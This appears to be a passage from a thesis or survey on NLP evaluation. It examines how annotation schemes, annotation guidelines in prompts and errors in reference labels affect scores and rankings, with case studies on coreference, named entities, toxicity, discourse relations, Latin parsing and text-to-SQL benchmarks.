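The Arabic parsing experiment varied how much labelled data each system had but kept the annotation scheme the same. Another way to find out how much of a system's lead comes from conventions is to keep the task and change the scheme. A system that is better at working out who "she" refers to should stay ahead when the rules for marking references change, provided that every system is given the new rules. If the lead disappears, it probably depended on the old conventions.

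### Three ways to change the scheme

Researchers have changed the scheme in three ways, and in each of them something else tends to change too.

| Design | What researchers do | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Score the same systems on another dataset for the same task, with its own scheme | The texts, the annotators and their error rate change along with the rules, and supervised systems never learn the new rules |
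| New instructions | Keep the texts and change the written rules in the prompt | The reference labels may still follow the old rules, and the model may know some of the rules from training |
| Common labels | Map the labels of several schemes onto one shared set | The mapping loses distinctions, and annotators may have used the same label differently |

A cleaner experiment would need the same texts labelled under two schemes, A and B. Let $s_{AB}$ be a system's score against scheme A's labels when its prompt contains scheme B's rules, and define the other three scores in the same way. The average benefit of having the right rules instead of the wrong ones is then

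$$R = \frac{(s_{AA} - s_{AB}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})}{2}$$

Suppose a system called Habit scores 75 against scheme A and 50 against scheme B, whichever rules it receives. Its $R$ is 0 because it has learned scheme A and ignores the prompt. A system called Reader scores 70 with the right rules and 55 with the wrong ones under both schemes, so its $R$ is 15. On a leaderboard that uses only scheme A, Habit beats Reader by five points.

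UD and SUD, the parsing schemes that treat prepositions differently, would suit this design because rules can convert trees from one to the other. Some of the experiments below measure two of the four scores, but none measures all four.

### Coreference under competing definitions

Coreference datasets use different rules for which expressions count as coreferring. Porada compares the rules of three large English datasets. OntoNotes contains news, conversations, web text and Bible passages. PreCo consists of texts from English comprehension exams, and Phrase Detectives consists of Wikipedia articles, fiction and technical writing.

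| Case | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is the teacher" | No link | Links "he" and "the teacher" | Marks a separate relation, not coreference |
| General statements, such as "dogs can bark" | Links "dogs" only in certain cases, for example to a later pronoun | Can link every mention of dogs | Can link every mention of dogs |
| "Sales grew. The growth surprised us." | Can link "grew" and "the growth" | No link | No link |

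One PreCo text explains that melting permafrost can destroy trees, and that when holes form in the ground, trees fall into them and die. PreCo links the two mentions of "trees". The OntoNotes rules would normally keep them separate, and a system trained on OntoNotes leaves them unlinked. Both choices are defensible, since both mentions refer to trees in general but the text never mentions any particular tree twice.

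To measure how such differences affect scores, Porada trained three copies of the coreference system LingMess, one on each dataset, all with the same underlying language model. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the usual three formulas.

| Test set | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo | Trained on Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 80.9 | 55.4 | 43.3 |
| PreCo | 64.5 | 77.1 | 50.8 |
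| Phrase Detectives | 70.8 | 60.9 | 44.3 |
| OntoGUM (OntoNotes rules, other genres) | 66.7 | 52.9 | 48.9 |

The OntoNotes copy scores 25 points higher than the PreCo copy on OntoNotes but almost 13 points lower on PreCo. Much of the reversal comes from cases that the two datasets define differently. On general nouns in PreCo, such as "trees", the PreCo copy has a B³ score of 70.5 and the OntoNotes copy 12.0. On sentences like "He is the teacher", they score 63.7 and 0.8. These two types and two others that the datasets define differently make up about a third of PreCo's mentions. The PreCo copy also marked 1,158 cases of the "He is the teacher" type in the OntoNotes test texts, where only a few are labelled.

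OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes rules, but the OntoNotes copy still scores 14 points lower on it than on OntoNotes. On the five datasets with other rules, its score falls by 10 to 22 points. New genres and new annotators may therefore lower scores about as much as a new definition does. OntoGUM is an imperfect control, because a program converted its labels from another scheme, and some of the systems' "errors" on it look correct. In "the bed itself", for example, Link-Append linked "itself" to the bed, but the reference labels don't.

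The copy trained on Phrase Detectives does badly even on the Phrase Detectives test set, where the copy trained on OntoNotes beats it by more than 26 points. Players of an online game labelled its training data, while experts labelled the test set. Training data that follows the same annotation scheme as the test set may help little if the labels are noisy or if two groups of annotators apply the scheme differently.

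Rankings can also change between systems with different designs. Link-Append, the system that writes its answers as text, leads the OntoNotes copy of LingMess by 2.4 points on OntoNotes and beats it on four of the five datasets with other annotation rules. It loses on the fifth, a collection of English fiction called LitBank, by 64.3 to 65.5. LitBank's annotators labelled only pronouns and a few categories such as people and places, and LingMess tends to mark fewer mentions. Porada suggests that this tendency, which lowers its score elsewhere, may help on LitBank. But the test has only ten documents, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance.

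All of these systems are supervised. Elsewhere in the thesis, Porada finds that prompted LLMs beat other approaches on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which grammatical clues such as gender can't settle what a pronoun refers to. But they do worse than a supervised system on some of the naturally occurring pronouns in OntoNotes and similar datasets. The advantage of prompting therefore doesn't always carry over to ordinary text, though the two kinds of test differ in the type of pronoun as well as the annotation rules.

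### Giving a model the annotators' guidelines

LingMess has to be retrained to follow PreCo's rules, but a prompted model can be given them in its prompt. Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) tried this with named entities in *Universal NER v2*, a project that labels people, organisations and locations in 22 languages under one set of guidelines. They gave those guidelines to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini, and deliberately did no further work on the prompt.

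Agreement was measured by F1, with one annotator's labels as the reference for the other's. Human annotators agreed with one another at an average of 0.741. Of the three models, Claude came closest to the humans, with an average of 0.497.

Some of the shortfall comes from GPT marking too many entities. In the English part of PUD, a set of 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences available in many languages, humans marked 682 entities and GPT marked 1,262. Even if GPT had found all 682, its precision would be only 54% and its F1 about 0.70. Blevins and colleagues think the extra entities include general references to organisations, perhaps phrases like "the company". If so, GPT probably understood the phrases well enough but didn't apply the rule about what counts as a name. The models also missed finer rules, such as the one that counts geopolitical entities as organisations rather than locations.

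In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30 to 60% fewer entities than the humans did. Conventions are a less likely explanation here, because the guidelines were the same as for English. One possible cause is that the models are weaker in these two languages.

Agreement between humans was much lower for organisations, at 0.443 in the Korean test data and 0.493 in the Greek, even though the annotators, unlike the models, could discuss difficult cases. The annotators were volunteers who coordinated their work on a chat server.

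For comparison, Blevins and colleagues trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, on labelled sentences in one language and tested it on others. It usually scored above 0.60 when both languages were European. Labelled examples in the right scheme, even in a different language, may have helped more than the written rules did. The comparison is loose because the LLMs' averages include languages such as Korean, on which XLM-R also did worse. The team chose its LLMs partly for their low cost, so the strongest models could probably do better with the same guidelines.

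### How many points the guidelines are worth

Stronger models do gain from reading the annotation guidelines. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned the model GoLLIE to follow guidelines written as code comments. It did better with the guidelines than without them on label sets it had not seen in training.

In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) asked general models, without training them further, to find medical terms in research abstracts. The prompt contained either little more than the names of the labels, the guidelines that human annotators had used, or a version of those guidelines that an LLM had revised. A term counted only if the model got both its exact boundaries and its type right.

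| Dataset | Model | Label names only | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek (reasoning model) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek (reasoning model) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

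The guidelines added 27 points to GPT-5's score on NCBI Disease but only 5 on BC5CDR. The difference makes sense given the labels. BC5CDR has labels for chemicals and diseases, which most readers would mark in much the same way. NCBI Disease separates specific diseases from classes of disease, has another label for diseases that modify a noun, and treats "breast and ovarian cancer" as a composite. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have learned enough medicine from labelling instructions to gain 27 points. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the models' low scores without guidelines to a mismatch of conventions rather than missing knowledge.

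This is the most direct measurement in this section of how much a convention affects scores, because the model, texts and reference labels all stay the same. Its weakness is possible contamination, since both datasets are about a decade old and GPT-5 may have been trained on the abstracts, the labels and even the guidelines. If so, the guidelines in the prompt might work partly by signalling which dataset the text comes from.

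The revision procedure resembles training a new annotator. The model labels ten documents, and the program compares its labels with the reference and finds the most common kind of disagreement. The model then drafts a rule for it and adds the rule to the guidelines. On NCBI Disease, GPT-5 initially missed seven mentions of disease classes in the ten documents. After it received a rule about conditions that appear in lists, as in "a family with microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature", it missed only one.

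On 100 other documents, the revised guidelines raised scores by only 1 to 3 points. The gains were statistically significant for Gemini on every dataset, less consistently for GPT-5, and not significant for DeepSeek. Some new rules also introduced errors.

Supervised systems have scored about 92 on the official NCBI Disease test. The set-up and documents were different, but that score is so far above 76 that written rules probably can't yet replace several hundred labelled abstracts.

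### When the label already means something to the model

A new rule may conflict with what a model has already learned about a word. Researchers use "toxic", for example, in several senses. In some datasets, it covers only attacks on people because of their race, religion or the like, while in others it includes any disruptive behaviour in an online game.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 messages from each of five such datasets. The models' average accuracy was 80.3% when the prompt only named the category, 82.0% when it also included the dataset's own definition, and 81.6% when it included both the definition and four labelled examples.

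Definitions, examples and automatic prompt optimisation corrected only 34.8% of the answers that models had got wrong without help. They corrected about half of the errors that a model had made with a stated confidence between 60 and 70%, but 20.8% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%.

About one answer in five was wrong at the start, so correcting 34.8% of the errors should have raised accuracy by about 7 points. It rose by less than 2, so the longer prompts must also have turned right answers into wrong ones for about 5 in every 100 messages. Some of the "corrections" may therefore be little more than the model switching its answer on borderline messages.

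Some persistent errors may also be mistakes in the reference labels. If an annotator wrongly marked a harmless message as toxic, a model that applies the definition correctly will keep giving an answer that counts as an error. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce one known bias, the labelling of African American English as toxic, and every model still corrected fewer than half of its errors. That makes this bias an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out ordinary labelling mistakes.

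The study's most useful idea is a measure of how well a model's existing concept of toxicity fits a dataset. The researchers ask the model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. They then compare this explanation with the dataset's definition using sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average similarity over six encoders is the model's Definition-Specific Familiarity with that dataset.

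Across 54 model-dataset pairs (nine models and six datasets), familiarity had a correlation of 0.41 with accuracy when the prompt contained no definition. The calculation removes average differences between datasets, so an easy dataset can't produce the correlation. Three measures of how well a model could reproduce the messages themselves correlated slightly negatively with accuracy, which suggests that memorised text did not cause the better scores.

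A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation, and the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.15 to 0.62. A simpler explanation is that stronger models may both write better definitions and label messages better. The calculation doesn't control for differences in general ability between models.

If familiarity matters in its own right, a prompted model can benefit from conventions without in-scheme data or tuning, because its training may have given it a concept close to the one the annotators used. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that conventions usually put a pipeline without in-scheme training data at a disadvantage. They probably do in parsing, where few people outside linguistics use the labels, but conventions for labels such as "toxic" or "organisation" could help or hurt.

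### Deliberately wrong definitions

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions taken from other datasets, but still scored them against the original labels. Narrow definitions made the models apply the label 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely, and the broadest made them apply it 13 points too often. Yet average accuracy stayed between 76.4% and 82.6%, and one of the borrowed definitions did slightly better than the original.

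Such small changes in accuracy don't prove that models keep using their own concepts, because most answers would stay the same even if a model followed the new definition perfectly. "Good game, everyone" is harmless under all the definitions, and a racial slur is toxic under nearly all of them. The models' stated confidence also hardly changed, so users can't tell from it that they have supplied the wrong definition.

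Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, made the conflict more obvious by swapping definitions within a task. In one of their datasets, e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). After a swap, "neutral" might have the definition of "contradiction". They scored answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing.

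GPT-4 scored 0.83 on e-SNLI with the correct definitions and averaged 0.74 with swapped definitions. A model that followed every swapped definition exactly would score about −0.2, because most of its answers would be wrong by the original labels. GPT-4 therefore mostly kept to the usual meanings on e-SNLI, although Mohammadi and colleagues conclude from their swaps that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. On a mental health dataset, GPT-4's score fell from 0.35 to 0.17, so the supplied definitions had more influence there.

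A model that ignores an absurd rule may still have understood it. A person whose instructions define "contradiction" as a sentence that must be true would suspect a misprint. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly incorrect definitions for e-SNLI, it pointed out the conflict and declined to answer. Unfamiliar but sensible rules, like the NCBI rule for composite diseases, are a better test of understanding, and GPT-5 followed rules of that kind fairly well.

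### Seventeen labels for six frameworks

Researchers can also try to remove the differences between schemes. DISRPT 2025 was a shared task on discourse relations, the ways in which parts of a text relate to each other. In "I bought it because it was funny", for example, the second part gives the cause of the first, and a reader could infer this even without "because". Linguists use several frameworks to label these relations, so the organisers mapped the labels of 39 datasets, in 16 languages and six frameworks, onto a common set of 17.

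Turk, Comitogianni and Kosseim (2025), in *CLaC at DISRPT 2025*, compared prompting with training on the development data. Their trained model, built on XLM-R, chose the right label 67.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.0, which they tested on samples to save money, scored 40.9% with a prompt that listed the 17 labels. Adding four labelled examples didn't help (39.9%), and adding eight lowered the score to 34.7%. Four or eight examples are too few to show how annotators use 17 labels, let alone how usage varies among 39 datasets.

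The gap between the two systems varied greatly by framework. It was 15 points on the one dataset that follows an ISO standard and 46 on those that follow SDRT, a framework often used for dialogue. The gap would probably be more even if Claude were simply worse at seeing how sentences connect. But the kind of text also varies by framework in this collection. Much of the SDRT material is chat between game players, so the framework may not be the cause of the larger gap.

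Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, warn that even when datasets share a label set, their annotators may apply the same label in subtly different ways. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, and put each dataset's name, language and framework into every prompt so that the model could learn how that dataset's annotators use the labels. The system averaged 71.3% over 38 datasets.

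When Ju and colleagues left those names out, the effect was small for many datasets, and accuracy sometimes rose. Either local annotation habits matter less than they feared, or the model can recognise a dataset from its texts. On a COVID-19 dataset for which it had no training data of the same kind, the system reached 68.2%. This is fairly good evidence that a fine-tuned model learns something about discourse relations that carries over to new texts, at least once someone has mapped the labels.

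*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a probing experiment, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a label from a model's internal activity. According to Turk and colleagues, the main finding is that LLMs, especially those trained on many languages, can generalise discourse information across languages and frameworks. Model size alone did not lead to success.

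This is evidence for general ability, from a method that doesn't depend on how a model words its answer. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the model will use the information it contains when prompted. Claude's 40.9% suggests that much of a prompted model's difficulty may lie in matching what it has worked out to 17 technical labels, though this is a guess because the two studies used different models.

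### Is following a rulebook a form of understanding?

If GPT-5 scores 27 points higher after reading the guidelines, the gain depends on reading comprehension, even if the points come from following conventions. GPT-5 has to learn those conventions from a document written for human experts, with definitions, exceptions and borderline cases, and apply them to abstracts that the document doesn't mention. A supervised parser doesn't need reading comprehension to learn a scheme from labelled sentences.

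The effect of reasoning supports this view. With the same guidelines, GPT-5's score on NCBI Disease rose from 0.69 at a low reasoning setting to 0.73 at a high one, and Gemini's rose from 0.48 to 0.63. If the models merely used the guidelines to recall memorised labels, extra reasoning would probably matter less. But Kim and colleagues saw a similar, weaker trend without guidelines, so reasoning may also help with the task itself.

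If a model fails to follow new annotation rules, that is only weak evidence that it lacks understanding. Fluent speakers also misapply such rules at first, which is why annotation projects train newcomers, and the Universal NER volunteers still disagreed about organisations. Success is evidence of understanding only if the model uses the text of the rules. The fine-tuned relation extractor did not, since it did as well with a random code as with instructions.

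Even a model that applies annotation guidelines perfectly has shown only one kind of understanding. The guidelines are explicit and literal, and each decision usually concerns a sentence or two. A person could apply them without error and still miss the irony in a novel or a gap in an argument.

Memorization remains the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the guidelines of established benchmarks are public. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a scheme after a model's training has ended. For instance, the scheme might make the last word the head of every phrase, except in questions. A linguist could learn to parse that way in an afternoon, and the model's training data could not have included a treebank annotated under the new rules.

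## Blind re-judging and corrected reference labels

A system can lose points because the reference labels are wrong, and it can gain points by making the same mistakes as the annotators. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask experts to recheck the labels. In a blind review, the experts see the system's answer and the reference side by side, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. In a correction study, they correct the reference labels and rescore the systems.

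These methods don't detect the same errors. Let $s$ be a system's score, the share of items on which it matches the reference. Let $m$ be the share on which the system is right and the reference wrong, and $c$ the share on which both make the same mistake. If each item has one right answer, the system's true accuracy is

$$a = s + m - c$$

Reviewing only the items where a system disagrees with the reference labels measures $m$, the share of items where the system is right and the reference is wrong. It can't detect $c$, the share where both make the same mistake, so it can only raise the system's score. Suppose a system matches the reference on 80 of 100 items, but 5 of those matches are shared mistakes. If judges side with the system on 8 of the 20 disagreements, the review would put its accuracy at 88%, while correcting all the labels would put it at 83%.

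### A language model that edits a parser's work

EvaLatin 2026, a Latin parsing contest, produced one of the few blind reviews of an LLM pipeline. *THIVLVC* (Pommeret, Wagret and Deret, 2026) describes a system that starts with the output of UDPipe, a trained parser. The system then searches the CIRCSE treebank for five sentences of about the same length as the input and with a similar sequence of parts of speech. Gemini 3 Flash receives the parse, the five examples and the Universal Dependencies guidelines, along with a prompt to act as the "Latin Chief Annotator" and return improved heads and labels.

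According to the contest's web page, LT4HALA's *EvaLatin*, the organisers provided no training set but let teams use any treebank and any LLM. They also gave every team the correct word divisions, parts of speech and inflections, which rules out the numbering errors that probably distorted the comparison on SpokeBench.

The test texts were a tragedy by Seneca and prose by Thomas Aquinas. The table gives CLAS, a version of LAS that counts only content words, not prepositions, conjunctions and other function words.

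| Text | Subtypes of labels | UDPipe alone | Gemini without examples | Gemini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | counted | 79.41 | 74.04 | 80.92 |
| Prose | ignored | 83.07 | 81.52 | 86.60 |
| Poetry | counted | 56.94 | 72.71 | 74.03 |
| Poetry | ignored | 57.24 | 76.00 | 76.08 |

On prose, Gemini made a good parse worse when it had only the guidelines. The score fell by 5.4 points, but by only 1.6 when the scorer ignored subtypes, so most of the loss came from subtypes. Adding examples then raised the score by 6.9 points, or 5.1 ignoring subtypes, so the examples must have taught Gemini more than subtypes. The scores don't show whether the rest of the gain came from learning other conventions or from better parsing. On poetry, the examples added 1.3 points, but almost nothing when the scorer ignored subtypes.

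The poetry results are better evidence of language ability. With no examples, Gemini improved on UDPipe by almost 16 points. However, UDPipe parsed the poetry poorly, so there was much more to correct.

### Whether the examples gave the test away

If the treebank that supplied the examples contained the test play, the pipeline could have copied some answers. Universal Dependencies' *UD Latin CIRCSE* lists three of Seneca's tragedies (*Hercules Furens*, *Agamemnon* and *Oedipus*) and Tacitus's *Germania* as the contents of release 2.17. The sentence codes in the blind review show that the poetry test came from a fourth tragedy, *Phoenissae*. CIRCSE, the research centre in Milan that made the treebank, has since added that play to its own online copy.

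The examples therefore came from the same author as the poetry test, but almost certainly from different works. They also came from the same research centre as the published parse of *Phoenissae*, so they closely match its annotation scheme. The treebank contains nothing by Aquinas, yet examples helped much more on Aquinas than on Seneca, so familiarity with the author can't explain their benefit.

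Supervised systems also had access to Aquinas's works. RESILIENCE, a European research infrastructure for religious studies, describes the Index Thomisticus Treebank as a parsed corpus of his works. Matsuda and Asahara included both it and the CIRCSE treebank in the training data for their fine-tuned Gemma 2.

*Overview of the Dependency Parsing Task at EvaLatin 2026* (Iurescia, Passarotti and Sprugnoli, 2026) presents the contest as a comparison of current approaches to Latin. There were eight submissions, and the official ranks of Matsuda and Asahara's two entries help to place the others. The version of THIVLVC with examples came fourth on prose by CLAS with subtypes, between entries that scored 81.35 and 80.60, and was in the top three when subtypes were ignored. The version without examples was sixth or lower on prose, whether or not subtypes were counted. Both versions were in the top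 four on poetry.

Matsuda and Asahara's better entry scored only 60.8 on poetry, although its training data included three other Seneca tragedies annotated in the same scheme. Gemini scored 72.7 without examples. Training on the same author and annotation scheme was therefore not enough to match Gemini, whose lead more likely comes from a stronger backbone model and, possibly, prior knowledge of the play. *Phoenissae* has been in print for centuries, with translations that make clear who does what to whom. Gemini also started from UDPipe's parse.

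### What the blind judges decided

Pommeret and colleagues showed two annotators 300 cases in which their system and the reference disagreed, with the two analyses labeled only A and B. The annotators could prefer either analysis, call both wrong, call the case undecidable, or say they didn't know.

They favoured different sides. One preferred the reference 137 times and the system 126 times, while the other preferred the reference 110 times and the system 143 times. In the 224 cases where both picked a winner, they agreed on 167 (75%), where chance would give about 50%. Cohen's kappa was 0.49 for these cases and 0.32 over all five possible verdicts.

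Of the 167 unanimous verdicts, 89 went to the system and 78 to the reference, so the system won 53.3%. The 95% confidence interval is

$$0.533 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{167}}$$

or roughly 46% to 61%. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. The review therefore doesn't show that either side is better. But a reference that loses about half of its disputes can't serve as the sole standard of correctness for those cases.

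The verdicts differ more clearly when sorted by what was in dispute. In 74 of the unanimous cases, the system and the reference had chosen different heads, and the verdict favored the system in 49 (66%). In the other 93, they agreed on the head and differed only in the label, and the verdict favored the reference in 53. The choice of head depends more directly on how someone reads the sentence, while the choice of label depends more on the annotation scheme. This pattern would be expected if Gemini interpreted the Latin well but applied the annotation conventions imperfectly. The evidence is only suggestive, because the verdicts could have been split in several other ways and one misreading can cause several wrong heads.

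Some disagreements are about meaning. In *hic rapax torrens cadit*, *hic* can mean "this" or "here", so the line means either "this violent torrent falls" or "a violent torrent falls here". Others come from plain errors in the reference. It labels the preposition *ex* ("from") as a clause marker in one sentence and, correctly, as a preposition in another. It also gives the complement of *pertineo* ("to concern") different labels in two sentences with the same construction.

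Conventions conflict over how to label the adverb *unde* ("from where" or "hence"). CIRCSE's treebank labels it *advmod:lmod*, an adverb of place, in a sentence by Tacitus. The Aquinas test labels it plain *advmod*, for example where Aquinas uses it to conclude that theology is the highest wisdom. Pommeret and colleagues consider both labels defensible, because the word can express a place of origin and a logical step at once. THIVLVC used the treebank's label and lost credit, so retrieved examples can also lead a system to use a convention that differs from the test's.

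Some of the disputes the system lost can't be excused in this way. It repeatedly labelled participles as ordinary adjectives, although both the guidelines in its prompt and the treebank distinguish the two.

The verdicts would justify a higher score for THIVLVC. Both annotators preferred its answer in 89 of the 300 cases, or 30%. If those cases are typical, crediting them would raise its LAS on prose from 83.3 to about 88. UDPipe and the other entries might gain as much from the same review, but nobody reviewed their answers. Pommeret and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators belonged to their team. Someone who knew the system's usual choices, such as its label for *unde*, could have recognised its answers despite the neutral names.

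### Corrected answers to database questions

The largest studies that correct reference labels concern text-to-SQL, the task of translating plain-language questions into SQL, the standard database query language. A scorer runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database and counts the answer as right if the results match. LLM pipelines hold many of the top places on BIRD, the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmark.

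*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers (62.8%). An LLM agent flagged suspicious items, and human SQL experts made every final decision. In one faulty item, the annotators equated "grades 1 through 12" with a column that includes kindergarten. The most common cause was that annotators misunderstood the database. The faulty items also include questions with more than one reasonable reading.

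The team then drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41, the question itself in 19 and the background information in 17. They tested all 16 leaderboard systems that they could run themselves on both versions.

| System | Rank before correction | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
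| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Correcting the labels turned an average of 16.4 answers per system from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the old labels had understated scores by about 8 points on average. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. Twelve of its answers became right after changes to the reference query alone. In five of those cases, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT, which keeps a query from counting the same thing twice. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%, losing credit on two of the same questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotators.

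The old and new rankings had a correlation of only 0.32. The small sample is probably not the main reason for the low correlation, since the ranking on the 100 uncorrected questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set. With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the old leaderboard may still give some information about which system is better.

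The ranking also depends on what the experts chose to repair. When they corrected only the queries and left unclear questions unchanged, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the one after full correction. Because the experts revised items until they and the LLM agent agreed, the new labels may lean towards answers an LLM would give.

### Learning the annotators' mistakes

Systems that learn from a benchmark's training data can pick up its errors. Contextual-SQL used BIRD's training set to train the model that selects its final answer, and OpenSearch-SQL took examples for its prompts from the same set. This may help explain why both former leaders fell, though the rescoring alone can't prove it.

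*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) tests the idea more directly. Zhu and Choi corrected about 2,500 of BIRD's training questions, then trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on either these or the original training set, which is 3.8 times as large. When scored against corrected test labels, the model's accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points after training on the original data and rose by about the same amount after training on the corrected data. They attribute the loss to training that rewarded the model for reproducing faulty answers.

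Some of the benefit could come from learning the correctors' conventions, because members of the same research group worked on both the training and test corrections. Their checklist specifies how to treat ties, duplicates and missing values, and some of those choices could have been different. But these conventions don't explain all of the benefit, because another model, Qwen3-235B, also improved on two versions of Spider 2.0, whose answers other people wrote. It scored 12 and 14 points higher after training on the corrected data than after training on the original data.

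Training on examples labelled under the benchmark's scheme teaches a system the scheme, but also the annotators' habits and mistakes. A supervised system can earn points for learning both, while a prompted system can lose points for a correct answer that differs from the annotators' label.

Without a pipeline, the trained Kimi model reached 93.8% on questions whose wording had also been corrected. OpenSearch-SQL, running on GPT-5.2, scored 88.2% on the same questions and 82.9% on a version that kept the unclear wording. Even for the Kimi model, 69% of the remaining failures on the two versions came from reasonable readings that differed from the reference.

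### How much of a leaderboard survives

BIRD's makers published a revised development set in November 2025, but many errors remain. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 questions by hand and found 68 errors in the earlier version, 47 of which remained after the revision. Using an automatic auditor calibrated against this sample, they estimate the revised set's error rate at about 37% (95% interval 30% to 43%). Published estimates for BIRD range from 7% to over 50%, partly because auditors disagree on what counts as an error.

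To see how such errors affect rankings, Zhou and colleagues considered a worst case. Correcting one faulty question could move two systems in opposite directions, and so change the gap between them by $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of questions. If $e$ questions are faulty and their effects are independent, the standard deviation of the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{e}}{N} = \frac{2\sqrt{564}}{1534} \approx 3.1\%$$

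A lead would have to exceed 1.645 times that, about 5.1 points, to be secure at the 95% level. The top system on the development set doesn't lead any of the next 20 by that much. The margin needed is probably smaller, since similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same corrections. However, the calculation assumes that errors don't systematically favour one kind of system, and the experiments on learned mistakes give reason to doubt that.

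BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which may have the same faults. The official and development rankings agree more closely than Zhou and colleagues would expect if the development ranking were as noisy as they estimate and the hidden labels were clean. Shared errors could cause this, but so could real differences in ability that are too small to distinguish from noise under their model.

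The auditor's results also show why shared mistakes are hard to find. It compares the reference with queries from four LLMs and caught 127 of 134 wrong queries in a hand-checked collection. It caught only 4 of 7 errors caused by inconsistent data, because all four models used the same flawed database.

### Minimal correction and fluent rewriting

When systems correct learners' grammar, a good answer can be marked wrong even if the reference contains no error. Some references make only the changes needed to remove the mistakes, while others rewrite the sentence as a fluent speaker would say it. For "He explained me the reason why he was late," a minimal correction inserts "to" before "me", while a fluent one might be "He told me why he was late."

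Researchers often score this task with a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

The fluent version scores 0 against the minimal reference because it replaces "explained" and deletes "the reason", and neither edit is in that reference. The minimal version also scores 0 against the fluent reference. Less extreme rewriting also lowers the score. If a reference requires two edits and a system makes both plus three harmless ones, its precision is 40% and its recall is 100%, which gives an $F_{0.5}$ of 45%.

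MultiGEC-2025, a shared task on learners' writing in twelve languages, had separate tracks for minimal edits and fluent rewrites. The difference between these styles had already affected LLM results. In 2023, GPT-4 set a new high score on JFLEG, whose references are fluent rewrites, but scored below systems trained for the task on BEA-2019, whose references make minimal edits. A reader who saw only one of these results would have overestimated or underestimated GPT-4's command of English grammar.

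### Accepting several correct answers

When several answers are defensible, as with *unde*, Pommeret and colleagues suggest accepting all of them. *NL2SQLBench* (2026), a framework for testing text-to-SQL systems, recommends checking each answer against several acceptable queries, either by comparing their results or by asking an LLM whether the queries mean the same thing.

Accepting more answers as correct would remove an advantage that supervised systems have. Suppose 10% of words in a test have two defensible labels. A supervised parser that has learned the annotators' preferences picks their label 90% of the time, while a prompted model picks it half the time. The parser gains a 4-point lead even if it analyzes sentences no better than the model.

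The scorer has to accept whole analyses, though, not a mixture of parts. With a set $R$ of complete reference analyses, the score of an output $y$ should be

$$\max_{r \in R} \text{match}(y, r)$$

In "She sat on the chair", for example, UD treats "chair" as the head of "on", while SUD treats "on" as the head of "chair". If a scorer accepted either scheme's head for each word separately, a parser could attach the two words to each other and get full marks, even though neither scheme allows such a loop.

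Scoring by results can also reward a wrong query that returns the right answer by luck. One BIRD question asks for the slowest lap in a motor race, and the reference query sorted the times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:00". The mistake did not change the answer until Jin and Zhu added a driver with an eleven-minute lap to the database. Zhu and Choi measured a false positive rate of 32.8% when they rewarded queries for matching results. Accepting a longer list of answers gives wrong queries more chances to match one by luck.

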